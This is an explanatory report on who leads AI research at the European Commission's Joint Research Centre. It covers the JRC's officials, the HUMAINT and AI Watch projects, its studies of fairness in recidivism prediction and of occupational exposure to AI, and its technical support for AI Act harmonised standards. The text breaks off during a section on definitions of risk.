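# Who leads AI research at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre

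## The Joint Research Centre and the people in charge of it

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. Almost 3,000 staff at six sites do research that EU policymakers can use. AI became a separate subject there in 2017, and JRC scientists now supply technical evidence for the EU's laws on AI and online platforms.

No single person leads AI research at the Joint Research Centre (JRC). Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for startups, research and innovation, is politically responsible for the JRC. Bernard Magenhann runs it as director-general, its most senior official. Much of the AI research is done in a directorate called "Digital Transformation, AI and Data". Francesca Campolongo became its first director in 2023 and still held the post in July 2025. The heads of unit and lead scientists rank below the director. They include Emilia Gómez,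 who led HUMAINT, the JRC's project on human behaviour and machine intelligence, from its start.

| Post | Holder | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation | Ekaterina Zaharieva | June 2026 |
| Director-general | Bernard Magenhann | June 2026 |
| Deputy director-general | Maive Rute | In post from 1 September 2026 |
| Director, Digital Transformation, AI and Data | Francesca Campolongo | July 2025 |
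| Head of unit, Algorithmic Transparency | Alberto Pena Fernández | July 2025 |
| Head of unit, Cybersecurity and Digital Technologies | Igor Nai Fovino | June 2026 |
| Head of unit, Data Intelligence for Policy | Celina Ramjoué | August 2026 |
| Head of unit, Digital Economy | Michele Vespe | July 2025 |
| Team leader, HUMAINT | Emilia Gómez | Leader from the project's start |

The evidence is strongest for the people at the top of the table. Zaharieva and Magenhann both appear on the Joint Research Centre's *Organisation* page, which links to a list of board members dated 15 June 2026. The European Commission also gives Magenhann's title as director-general on a page with a curriculum vitae dated 1 July 2025, and he signed an agreement in that capacity on 4 June 2026. The Commission appointed Rute in July, as announced in *Commission appoints Maive Rute as Deputy Director-General of the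 Joint Research Centre* (2026). Rute is an Estonian official with more than 30 years' experience. She came from DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry, and had served once before as a deputy at the JRC, overseeing research on energy, transport and climate. Her specialities include standardisation, which could matter for AI because the AI Act relies on harmonised standards, European technical standards that firms can follow to be presumed compliant with the law.

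It is less clear whether the AI researchers answer to Rute. The JRC divides most of its directorates between two deputies. One oversees strategy, nuclear work, support services and the digital directorate, and the other oversees the economy, energy, natural resources, security and health. The July announcement does not specify which group Rute would take. Matthias Oel was acting deputy for the second group in July 2025.

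The most recent official source on the digital directorate is the Publications Office of the European Union's *Data Intelligence for Policy (JRC.T.5)*, an entry in the EU staff directory as of August 2026. It confirms the directorate's current name and Ramjoué's position but does not name the director, so the table lists Campolongo based on records from 2025.

### A science service inside the executive

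The JRC began as a nuclear laboratory. Its legal origin is the Euratom Treaty, the 1957 agreement on civil nuclear energy. Its largest site, at Ispra in northern Italy, passed from the Italian nuclear committee to the European Community on 1 March 1961. The Wikipedia article *Joint Research Centre* dates the rapid growth of non-nuclear research to 1973, with safety and the environment as the main early subjects. The Ispra reactor closed in 1983. Nuclear work continues, but the JRC now supports almost every area of EU policy, according to the European Commission's *Joint Research Centre* page.

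Besides Ispra and the Brussels headquarters, the Joint Research Centre's other sites are Geel in Belgium, Karlsruhe in Germany, Petten in the Netherlands and Seville in Spain. Seville is the most important site for work on algorithms because the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which provides technical support for enforcing platform law, is based there.

The JRC gets most of its money from the EU's research budget, through the Horizon Europe programme and a separate Euratom programme for nuclear research. Other Commission departments also pay it for specific work. Its annual budget was €372.5 million in 2017, according to the same Wikipedia article. That figure covers the whole organisation, including reactors, laboratories and environmental monitoring, so it doesn't show how much the JRC spends on AI.

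The JRC's work follows the Commission's work programme, which sets out what the institution intends to do over the next twelve months. Each department then writes a five-year plan with its objectives and a plan for the current year with its outputs, activities and resources. A Board of Governors, with high-level representatives from the member states, advises the director-general and the Commission on the JRC's strategic role and on its scientific, technical and financial management. National authorities designate the board's members and the Commission nominates them.

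The JRC also groups its projects by theme into "portfolios", of which it had 33 in December 2024. The AI portfolio includes some work from outside the digital directorate. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial intelligence and data* page lists three aims for the portfolio: to support EU policy with evidence, to contribute to research in AI and data science, and to get the JRC's own scientists to use AI well. The portfolio includes HUMAINT, ECAT and AI Watch, the service that monitors AI development and policy in Europe, as well as projects on public health, virtual worlds and survey methods. News items under the same heading between October 2025 and April 2026 covered AI as a tool for scientists, AI in cardiovascular care, and how algorithms add to political polarisation.

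The commissioner sets political direction and answers publicly for the JRC, but does not choose research methods or edit findings. The director-general controls the JRC's staff and money and signs agreements with outside bodies. A deputy director-general supervises a group of directorates. Each director decides how the directorate's units share the work and deals with the policy departments that request it. Heads of unit hire researchers and manage projects. They, or the lead scientists just below them, decide what to measure for a report on AI.

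The Commission itself appoints the Joint Research Centre's directors as well as its directors-general. Agence Europe's *Two new directors appointed to Joint Research Centre* (2022) reports that on 7 September 2022 the Commission chose directors for the directorates dealing with sustainable resources and with health.

All this is slightly at odds with the word "independent", which appears in nearly every official description of the JRC. Ballario, Calza and colleagues (2026), for instance, give the mission as "independent, evidence-based science for policy". The JRC is independent of companies and national governments, in the sense that neither pays for its core work or appoints its managers, but not of the Commission, which does both. The argument for this arrangement is that scientists inside the Commission can see draft laws and enforcement problems that a university group would learn of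 much later, if at all. The obvious worry is that the Commission also picks the questions, and may be slow to ask ones whose answers would embarrass it.

JRC reports carry a standard disclaimer that their contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position or opinion. The reason is partly constitutional, since the Commission takes its official positions collectively, through the college of commissioners, and scientific reports do not go through that procedure. The disclaimer allows researchers to publish results that count against current policy and the Commission to ignore them. Legally, it also means that a company cannot treat a JRC paper on, say, the meaning of "high-risk" as the Commission's binding reading of the law, even when the officials who apply that law asked for the paper.

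### The laws and the departments behind the demand

Two EU laws generate much of the demand for this research. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. It also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks of their services, including those from the algorithms that rank and recommend content.

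The Commission department responsible for both laws is DG CNECT, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. It makes digital policy and commissions much of the JRC's AI work. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of DG CNECT, not a separate agency. The Publications Office of the European Union's *EU Whoiswho* (2025), the official directory for November 2025, lists the office as the department's Directorate A. Its director is Lucilla Sioli, an economist who has worked at the Commission since 1997, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's undated profile, *Lucilla Sioli*. AI Week's profile, also titled *Lucilla Sioli*, describes her job as overseeing the implementation of the AI Act and coordinating work on trustworthy AI.

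The AI Office, which outsiders easily confuse with the JRC, can request information from the provider of a model and pursue a breach of the law. The JRC has neither power, but it can test a system, design a method of evaluation or assess a draft standard, and then give the result to officials who may or may not act on it. The JRC answers to Zaharieva, while the AI Office, as part of DG CNECT, answers to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. The JRC describes Zaharieva's task as putting research, innovation, science and technology at the centre of the economy, which is a much wider brief than AI.

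### The digital directorate and Francesca Campolongo

The JRC's directorate devoted mainly to digital technology took its present form in 2023. The news service Science|Business reported on the new directorate that July in *New Commission appointments spell changes in research, science and education directorates* (2023). The directorate's stated purpose was to conduct policy research for data management and to support and govern information and communications technology. AI was not part of that description.

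The Commission chose Campolongo to lead it. She already worked at the JRC, but her background was in testing quantitative models for policy, not in machine learning. She is a mathematician with a degree from Pisa and a doctorate from Griffith University in Australia on modelling and sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a model's output depends on each of its inputs. According to a biography on AI Watch, she had been at the JRC since 1998. From 2011 she led a team on macroeconomics and finance, whose work contributed to the EU's efforts to protect bank deposits and build a banking union, and from 2015 she led a project on how societies withstand shocks.

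Her public emphasis has been economic. In her 2025 slides, *Digital transformation in Europe*, Campolongo put competitiveness "at the core of the EU policy agenda" and illustrated Europe's "divergent economic trajectory" by comparing leading companies in 2003, 2012 and 2022, with Ford, Pfizer and General Motors first on the American list for 2003. The talk then turns to the EU's regulatory framework, followed by two examples of JRC research. This order suggests how a director in her position presents the subject to an outside audience: Europe has fallen behind, and regulation and research both have to be part of the answer.

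In July 2025 the directorate had six units, covering the digital economy, cybersecurity and digital technologies, algorithmic transparency, data governance, text and data mining, and advanced computing. It was then called "Digital Transformation and Data", and the official directory of 16 November 2025 still listed it under that name. By 21 May 2026 its name included "AI". *Open position at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre* (Minghini, 2026) used the new name when advertising a post in a "Digital and Data Sovereignty" unit. No unit had that name the summer before. The post involved developing AI-based tools and other methods for sharing data between organisations that need to trust one another. Ramjoué's unit also changed its name, from "Text and Data Mining" to "Data Intelligence for Policy".

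In 2023 the directorate's brief was data and computing. By 2026 its title included AI, and the name of a unit included "sovereignty", a political word for Europe's control over its own technology. These changes fit a shift in what the Commission wants from the JRC, but the new label doesn't necessarily mean new money or people, and some of the AI work predates it by years.

Algorithmic Transparency is probably the most important unit for AI policy. Its head, Alberto Pena Fernández, has a background in computing that goes back to the 1980s. *Alberto Pena*, a profile by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, treats the unit and ECAT as one. The unit also includes HUMAINT's line of research. In AI Watch's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (2026), the unit sought someone for its work on human behaviour and machine intelligence, with experience in benchmarking, user studies and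 red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The advertisement mentioned recommender systems and the protection of minors, both central concerns of the DSA, alongside support for EU AI policy. Pena Fernández therefore has to divide a limited number of specialists between the DSA and AI policy.

### The directors-general and AI

Three permanent directors-general have led the JRC since it began studying AI. None of them became known as an AI researcher, and they have influenced the field mostly through what they funded, organised or signed.

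Vladimír Šucha was director-general when HUMAINT and AI Watch began. The projects have produced many publications, but much less is on record about Šucha's personal views on AI, and it would be a mistake to read the reports of those years as statements of his beliefs.

Stephen Quest took over as director-general on 1 May 2020, when the Commission moved him from the tax and customs department "in the interest of the service", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *COLLEGE MEETING*. He had joined the Commission in 1993. His curriculum vitae, the European Commission's *Stephen Quest*, lists him as director-general for informatics from March 2013 to December 2015, so he had experience of running large computer systems. The World Science Forum's *Mr Stephen Quest* credits him with driving the Commission's digital transformation in that job, and lists his priorities at the Joint Research Centre as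 a more modern organisational culture and more innovation inside the institution.

Quest left little of substance on record about AI itself. IEU Monitoring listed him as a speaker at the launch of ECAT, alongside Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CNECT. The pairing reflected the arrangement between their departments, in which Viola's would enforce the law and Quest's would supply the scientists. Quest was also in charge when the Commission created the digital directorate and gave it to Campolongo. These organisational choices have outlasted him, but they are not a stated position on how Europe should develop or regulate AI.

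Quest left in May 2024 to head the department for human resources and security, and Magenhann became acting director-general of the JRC. He had once been acting head of the department Quest moved to, according to a photo caption on the JRC's site. In December 2024 the European Commission still listed him as both acting director-general and deputy director-general, with Salla Saastamoinen as the other deputy. He became director-general in 2025 and, according to the JRC's description of the job, is in charge of 50 large research facilities in five member states.

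Magenhann made his most direct public statement on AI in Brussels on 4 June 2026, when he and Andrea Lenzi, the president of Italy's National Research Council (CNR), signed a memorandum of understanding that sets a framework for scientific cooperation. The event focused on AI and cybersecurity. According to CNR (2026), Magenhann said that "some of the most significant opportunities and challenges of our time" lie at the "intersection of artificial intelligence and cybersecurity". He added that the agreement would help the two institutions combine their expertise and turn knowledge into practical solutions for Europe.

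*AI and Cybersecurity for a Trustworthy Digital Europe* (2026), the Joint Research Centre's programme, lists Nai Fovino and Jolita Butkeviciene, the director for innovation in science and policymaking, as the JRC members of the panel that followed. The Italian members were Francesco Saverio Cataliotti, of an institute for complex systems, and Fabio Martinelli, of an institute for high-performance computing and networking. CNR reports that the participants strongly agreed that digital systems should be "secure by design", meaning that engineers build protection in from the start rather than adding it after something has gone wrong.

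Few people in the field would dispute that principle, and Magenhann did not commit the JRC to a view on regulation, frontier models or how much risk those models carry. CNR's account of the memorandum gives no budget, list of projects or timetable. The memorandum gives Italian and JRC researchers a formal basis for joint work and strengthens the JRC's ties with Italy, which hosts its Ispra site.

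## HUMAINT, AI Watch and the first reports on AI, from 2017

### Emilia Gómez and the start of HUMAINT

Emilia Gómez came to AI policy from music information research, which uses computers to analyse, search and describe music. She led a laboratory in the field at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona. In 2017, when Vladimír Šucha was director-general, the JRC put her in charge of HUMAINT. The project belonged to the Centre for Advanced Studies, a JRC scheme for new problems on the border between science and policy. UPF's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* describes a three-year project in Seville on how machine learning might affect human behaviour and the welfare of society. Gómez was still recruiting her team at that point. She also continued to run the music laboratory, according to UPF.

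HUMAINT held its kick-off workshop at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) on 5 and 6 March 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The guests included neuroscientists, medical technology specialists, music researchers, and people from Telefónica, the bank BBVA's data company and the music service Pandora. According to UPF's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*, they were to draw up a research plan covering human and machine intelligence, how algorithms might change people's thinking and decisions, and what would need evaluation and regulation.

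By 2019 the team was working on criminal justice, jobs, social robots for children, and music and culture. In *HUMAINT*, Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021) committed the project to publishing its data, code and research protocols, so outsiders can check much of what follows. The JRC kept the team after the first three years. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*, the team now studies recommender systems, facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving, as well as the long-term effects of algorithms on children and mental health.

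Gómez is a team leader in the Algorithmic Transparency unit. She gave a TEDAI talk called *A Musical Approach to AI Regulation*, which the Joint Research Centre (JRC) summarises as a case for "effective and well-evidenced AI regulation". Biotech Spain's *Can algorithms effectively predict if a young person will reoffend* quotes her and Carlos Castillo, a UPF computer scientist, as saying that people should use algorithms in the justice system "critically and in collaboration with experts". In both cases, she mostly argues that systems should be tested properly before people rely on them and that rules should reflect the results. Neither statement calls for a ban or for leaving the technology alone. Her position also suits the JRC, because its job is to supply evidence.

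### Predicting which young offenders will reoffend

The remark about experts came out of a study with Castillo on juvenile justice in Catalonia, where professionals used SAVRY, the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth. The assessor rates a young person as low, moderate or high on 24 risk factors, such as earlier violence or poor school achievement, and records which of six protective factors are present. The assessor then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high, without using a formula. The process is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted to know whether a model could do as well with cheaper information.

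*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) starts from the records of 4,753 people who had offended between the ages of 12 and 17 and finished a juvenile sentence in Catalonia in 2010. The comparison covers only the 855 who had a SAVRY assessment, of whom 321 had reoffended by the end of 2015. Professionals made the assessments towards the end of the sentences, so the scores could not have affected the sentences.

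The team trained seven kinds of model on the SAVRY items, on "static" facts such as age, sex, nationality and criminal record, and on both together. They trained each model on part of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process with 50 different random starting points. They measured accuracy by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen reoffender than to a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

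| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sum of the 24 SAVRY risk ratings | 0.64 |
| Professional's overall judgement | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on SAVRY items | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on static facts | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.71 |

The paper's summary compares 0.71 with 0.64, but the gap is smaller when the comparison is with the professionals' own judgement. A model with only the SAVRY items did no better than the professionals. The improvement came from demographics and criminal history, which also made the unfairness worse.

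The team used three measures of fairness, each a ratio between one group and a reference group. Demographic disparity compares the shares of the two groups that a method labels high risk. The other two measures compare error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the method labels high risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The team marked 0.8 to 1.2 as a tolerable range, based on US practice that has no legal force in Catalonia.

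The study's percentages imply that 356 Spanish nationals and 178 foreigners in the sample did not reoffend. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model wrongly labels 89 of those Spaniards and 84 of those foreigners as high risk:

- Spanish false positive rate: 89 ÷ 356 = 25%
- Foreign false positive rate: 84 ÷ 178 = 47%
- Disparity: 47 ÷ 25 ≈ 1.9

The model makes about the same number of mistakes in each group, but a foreigner who would have stayed out of trouble is nearly twice as likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. The researchers found roughly the same pattern in the real models, which also treated men more harshly than women. The SAVRY total mostly stayed within the tolerable range, but not for young people of Maghrebi (north-west African) origin. In their overall judgement, the professionals labelled that group high risk even more disproportionately.

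The unfairness arises mostly because reoffending rates in the data differ between groups: 32% for Spaniards, 46% for foreigners, 40% for men and 20% for women. Other researchers had already proved that when such rates differ, no imperfect method can satisfy several of the common fairness measures at once. The models learned these differences and used them. Being Maghrebi or Latin American was among the most influential variables in the logistic regression, whereas the average SAVRY totals of foreigners and Spaniards differed by only about one point out of a possible 48. Deleting nationality from the data would not solve the problem, because other variables are correlated with it. Even the models that used only SAVRY items, which do not include nationality, gave unfair results for Maghrebi youths.

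The authors acknowledged weaknesses in the data. They measured reoffending by rearrest, so heavier policing of a minority would make its members look more dangerous than they are. The 855 also had a higher average risk of violence than the full group. Another problem is the small number of people behind each result. Only about 57 Maghrebi youths in the sample did not reoffend. The paper's error bars show how much results varied between the 50 runs and don't include the uncertainty of judging a population from 57 people.

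Later work confirmed the diagnosis but made it harder to draw firm conclusions. In *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020), Miron and Tolan separately tested the effects of different reoffending rates and of using facts linked to nationality or sex. Either could produce disparities, and correcting for them did not guarantee a fair outcome. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) used the Catalan records again, applying a different test to 4,652 cases. The uncertainty for small groups was so large that reliable statements about fairness were "near-impossible". The gap between foreigners and Spaniards rests on larger numbers, so it is much more reliable than the exact ratios for Maghrebi or Latin American youths. The question is still open, and *Scoping review on the integration of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Argudo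 Palacios and Mechraoui, 2026) reviewed attempts to combine models with structured tools like SAVRY.

### From work tasks to AI benchmarks

HUMAINT also tried to estimate which jobs AI research was most likely to affect. This is difficult because job descriptions and AI tests have little in common. A clerk writes emails and fills in forms, while researchers test AI systems on recognising photographs or playing Go. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, linked the two through 14 cognitive abilities. For example, a program that plays Go well needs memory, learning and planning, which many jobs also require.

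The team described 119 occupations by 59 tasks, using two surveys of workers, one European and one international, and O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Six researchers marked the abilities that each task strictly requires, discussed the results, and then marked them again. An ability counted if at least two researchers had marked it. AI specialists then linked the same abilities to 328 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. The team estimated how much effort was going into each benchmark by counting its appearances in AITopics, an archive of AI news and papers.

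General office clerks are one example of how the method works. The surveys ask how often people do things like reading letters or emails, and the team converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. All six researchers marked writing letters, memos or emails as requiring two abilities, "comprehension and expression" and "communication". All six also marked calculating prices, costs or budgets as requiring quantitative and logical reasoning. One researcher marked this task as requiring memory too, but one vote was not enough to include that ability.

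The team multiplied these links by how much of each task clerks do. They averaged similar tasks, so that a topic with many survey questions would not dominate, and scaled the results so that the clerk's 14 ability weights added up to 1. They then multiplied each weight (*w*) by the relative amount of AI research on that ability (*a*) and added up the products:

exposure = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₄*a*₁₄

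Clerical work depends heavily on abilities for handling ideas and information, an area of intense research, so clerks ranked 25th of the 119 occupations, with a score of 0.798. The score reflects that rank, not a 79.8% chance of losing the job.

Scaling the weights to sum to 1 means that progress in one ability raises a job's score less when the job also depends on others. A surgeon needs good vision and good hands, so progress in computer vision alone raises the surgeon's score less than that of someone who screens online images all day.

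Electrotechnology engineers ranked highest. Doctors scored 0.714, lorry and bus drivers 0.227, and domestic, hotel and office cleaners 0.034. Better-paid jobs were generally more exposed, whereas many economists think earlier waves of computerisation affected the middle of the labour market most. The authors expected AI to change jobs more often than it eliminated them, but their method doesn't test that.

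Some of the ranks are unstable. When the team varied the researchers' markings by one standard deviation, the rank for clerks ranged from 0.664 to 0.857, which is tolerable, but the rank for train drivers ranged from 0.252 to 0.966. Correlations with three rival measures of exposure were only 0.31 to 0.46. The document counts also look noisy. Go accounts for about 17% of the total on average over the decade, compared with less than 3% for ImageNet, the image-recognition test that did much to establish modern AI. The figure for Go was already high in 2009, long before computers beat the best players, so the search probably picked up the ordinary word "go" too.

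AI itself has changed the most since then. The scores use research activity from 2018, before chatbots built on large language models. Tolan and colleagues did foresee in 2021 that such models might affect work involving communication and comprehension. But their finding that little exposure came through abilities for dealing with people reflects what researchers were working on in 2018, and can't be assumed to hold today.

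Researchers can now also observe what people use AI for. *Working with AI* (2025) separates what users want to achieve from what the AI does for them, and takes account of how well the conversations go. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores all 19,265 O\*NET task statements to estimate how much of each job AI can do. Its estimates correlate at 0.60 with a measure of exposure based on observed use of Anthropic's models, but at only 0.48 among cognitive occupations. This supports the 2021 study's warning that technical ability alone does not decide where employers adopt AI. The ranking has aged badly, but the middle layer of abilities has lasted better. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) cites the HUMAINT study and again uses cognitive capabilities to compare AI with people's work.

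### "Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective"

While HUMAINT was starting these studies, a larger JRC group was writing *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (Annoni, Benczur and colleagues, 2018), a general account of AI for European policymakers. Massimo Craglia, at Ispra, edited it. Its authors included Gómez, Songül Tolan and Alessandro Annoni, who headed the Digital Economy unit.

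The Joint Research Centre (2018) launched the report on 4 December with an unusually dramatic message for a science service. Europe could choose "AI for society", a human-centred, ethical and secure approach, as an alternative to "AI for profit" and "AI for control". If it got AI wrong, European values might end up in "the dustbin of history". The report called for a coordinated strategy that would build on Europe's research and industry, its habit of balancing individual and social interests, and its diversity, which local data-sharing systems could turn into an advantage. It also argued that AI can flourish only with strong computing infrastructure and good data. It identified "edge" computing, which moves processing from large central facilities closer to the devices that use it, as an opportunity for Europe.

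The Commission and the member states published a joint plan on AI in the same month as the report's call for coordination, and the AI Act later gave legal force to the ethical part of the programme. The report probably deserves little credit for either. The Commission's AI strategy, published in April 2018, had already promised an "appropriate ethical and legal framework", so the JRC was supporting an existing policy.

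The point about computing and data has held up very well, but the hope for edge computing as an addition to central facilities looks weaker. Edge computing has uses, but the main advances in language models came from expensive, concentrated computing. The HUMAINT study of occupations had described this concentration by 2021, with OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft as an example. The contrast between profit and society has not held up well either, since Campolongo's slides of 2025 put competitiveness at the centre of EU policy.

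### AI Watch and its definition of AI

The JRC and DG CNECT launched AI Watch in December 2018 to monitor whether the joint plan of the same month was working. The *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) credits the original idea to officials at DG CNECT, in particular Juha Heikkilä and Cécile Huet. Annoni played a key part in setting up AI Watch, and his Digital Economy unit did the work. Representatives of all 28 countries then in the EU sat on a steering group and commented on early results.

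AI Watch tracked research and industrial capacity, national strategies, investment, the uptake of AI and its use in public services. One of its products, the AIcollaboratory, collected the benchmark results that HUMAINT used in the occupation study. Desruelle and colleagues promised an "independent assessment" of AI's effects on growth, jobs, education and society, though the Commission had helped write the plan that AI Watch was monitoring.

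The team had to define AI before it could count AI companies and research groups. In *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues collected definitions from 55 documents published between 1955 and 2019: 29 from governments and institutions, 23 from researchers and three from market analysts. Most definitions were vague and described an ideal more than anything measurable, but four features recurred: perceiving an environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving set goals.

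The starting point was the definition by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which covers all four. It describes human-designed systems that receive a complex goal, gather and interpret data about their surroundings, and decide on the best action. These systems can use symbolic rules or learn a numerical model.

A definition like that can't be used to search a database, so the team added a taxonomy and a list of keywords. The taxonomy has five core areas (reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception) and three that cut across them (integration and interaction, which includes robotics and automated vehicles; AI services; and ethics and philosophy). The team used software to help extract the keywords from a large body of AI literature. They could then search texts for these terms to find organisations active in AI.

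The AI Act's definition has a different purpose, which is to determine which products the law covers. It closely follows a text that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in November 2023. The central test, quoted in CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the inclusion of content makes the definition fit generative models. The system's objectives may be implicit, whereas the expert group's definition describes a system that is given a goal.

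The two approaches can classify the same organisation differently. An institute that publishes on the philosophy of AI belongs in the AI Watch taxonomy but may have no AI system for the law to regulate. A keyword search could miss a company with a regulated system if the company describes its product in other terms. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, published in October 2021 after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, took account of this by including the proposed legal definition while keeping the taxonomy and keywords for mapping the field.

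AI Watch ran as a monitoring programme from 2018 to 2022, according to the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch*, a page updated in May 2026. The page also states that the data in the programme's dashboards have not been updated since 2020, so they don't show the state of European AI today. The JRC still uses the AI Watch name for web pages with news and job advertisements, but its current reference point for its AI research is the Scientific AI Hub. According to the JRC's *About AI Watch*, the hub follows the use of AI in science, healthcare and public administration, assesses risks and opportunities, and develops methods for adopting AI in a trustworthy way.

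## Evidence and technical standards for the AI Act, from 2021

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, policymakers began to need the JRC's help with writing requirements that engineers could meet, beyond the definitions and statistics that AI Watch had given them. According to the JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026), its scientists helped to define terms such as "AI system" and "foundation model", worked on transparency and cybersecurity requirements, and advised during some of the most critical stages of the negotiations. This is the JRC's own account, and it gives no example of a clause that changed because of this work. The JRC's influence is easier to trace in the technical standards that set out how companies can comply.

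### How a standard acquires legal force

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, among other things, but it doesn't specify how accurate they must be or which tests to use. Since 1985, EU product legislation has set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards.

The process starts with a formal request from the Commission. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act. CENELEC handles electrotechnical standards and CEN handles general ones. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request to match the final law. JRC scientists can tell the Commission which standards exist and where the gaps are, but the Commission decides what to request.

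CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The national bodies appoint its experts. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it in a public enquiry, and the members then vote. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't write the text.

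JRC staff used to help with this monitoring. The European Commission described their help in the past tense in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said that seven observers were registered, all from DG CNECT. A few JRC staff still have access to the committee's documents.

The Commission then assesses each finished standard. It can hire outside consultants, but for the AI Act it has chosen the AI Office's own experts, with support from the JRC. In a rehearsal in February 2025, about a dozen officials from DG CNECT and the JRC reviewed all the drafts against a checklist. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence of the company. The reviewers found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and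 with how they fitted together. JRC scientists can advise rejecting a standard, but the Commission decides.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can respond by keeping, restricting or withdrawing the reference. The JRC has no vote at this stage either.

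### Josep Soler Garrido and the standards reports

Josep Soler Garrido is the JRC scientist most closely associated with this work. He is the first author of the JRC's two main reports on AI Act standards, and he co-wrote a leaflet about ECAT with Emilia Gómez and others (Gomez Gutierrez, Soler Garrido and colleagues, 2024). Several of his co-authors belong to the group of researchers around HUMAINT.

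Stefano Nativi and Sarah de Nigris began the series in 2021 by comparing existing and planned international standards with the requirements in the Commission's draft law. In 2023 Soler Garrido and HUMAINT colleagues extended the comparison to standards from IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Such a mapping lists, for each legal requirement, the standards on the same subject and what they leave out. This is a sensible first step, but two documents about "risk management" can have quite different aims.

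In January 2023, JTC 21 proposed a road map after surveying existing standards, mostly from the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. According to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the JRC then evaluated the road map. Soler Garrido wrote the analysis with Delia Fano Yela, Cecilia Panigutti and five others. They found that international standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the law was meant to protect people. This was a problem for JTC 21, which could have saved a great deal of time by adopting the international standards.

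The fourth report, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, is a Joint Research Centre policy brief from October 2024. De Nigris was again an author. The brief covers the ten areas in the Commission's request and sets out what each standard should contain and which international work the committee could reuse.

| Area | What the standard should contain | International work to build on |
|---|---|---|
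| Risk management | Ways to find and reduce risks to people, with tests to prove that they work | Little, because ISO/IEC work defines risk differently |
| Data | Checks on quality and bias, chosen to fit the system's risks | Partial |
| Record keeping | A minimum set of events to log, and a logging plan | None named |
| Transparency | Information that lets users understand and oversee the system | An ISO/IEC taxonomy, if it covers risks to people |
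| Human oversight | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing them | None named |
| Accuracy | Rules for justifying measures and thresholds | Drafts for language and vision systems |
| Robustness | Tests under errors and faults | Some ISO/IEC techniques |
| Cybersecurity | Plans against ordinary attacks and AI-specific ones, such as poisoned training data | The ISO/IEC 27000 family, in part |
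| Quality management | Company procedures covering the product's whole life | Some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Conformity assessment | Procedures for checking systems, and criteria for the people who check them | ISO's general toolbox |

The brief calls for standards that are precise but still usable for many kinds of product. A single accuracy threshold would make no sense for both a CV screener and a medical device, so the brief mostly calls for rules on how a company chooses its measures, justifies them and tests the result. The standards must also contain requirements, because a document that contains only guidance can't support a presumption of compliance. The Commission's request leaves out the duties for general-purpose models, but the standards still have to work for high-risk systems that contain such models.

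The brief has no legal force and carries the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. JTC 21 was free to ignore it, but some JRC staff later helped review the drafts, so the committee had good reason to take it seriously.

### Risk to a company and risk to a person

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

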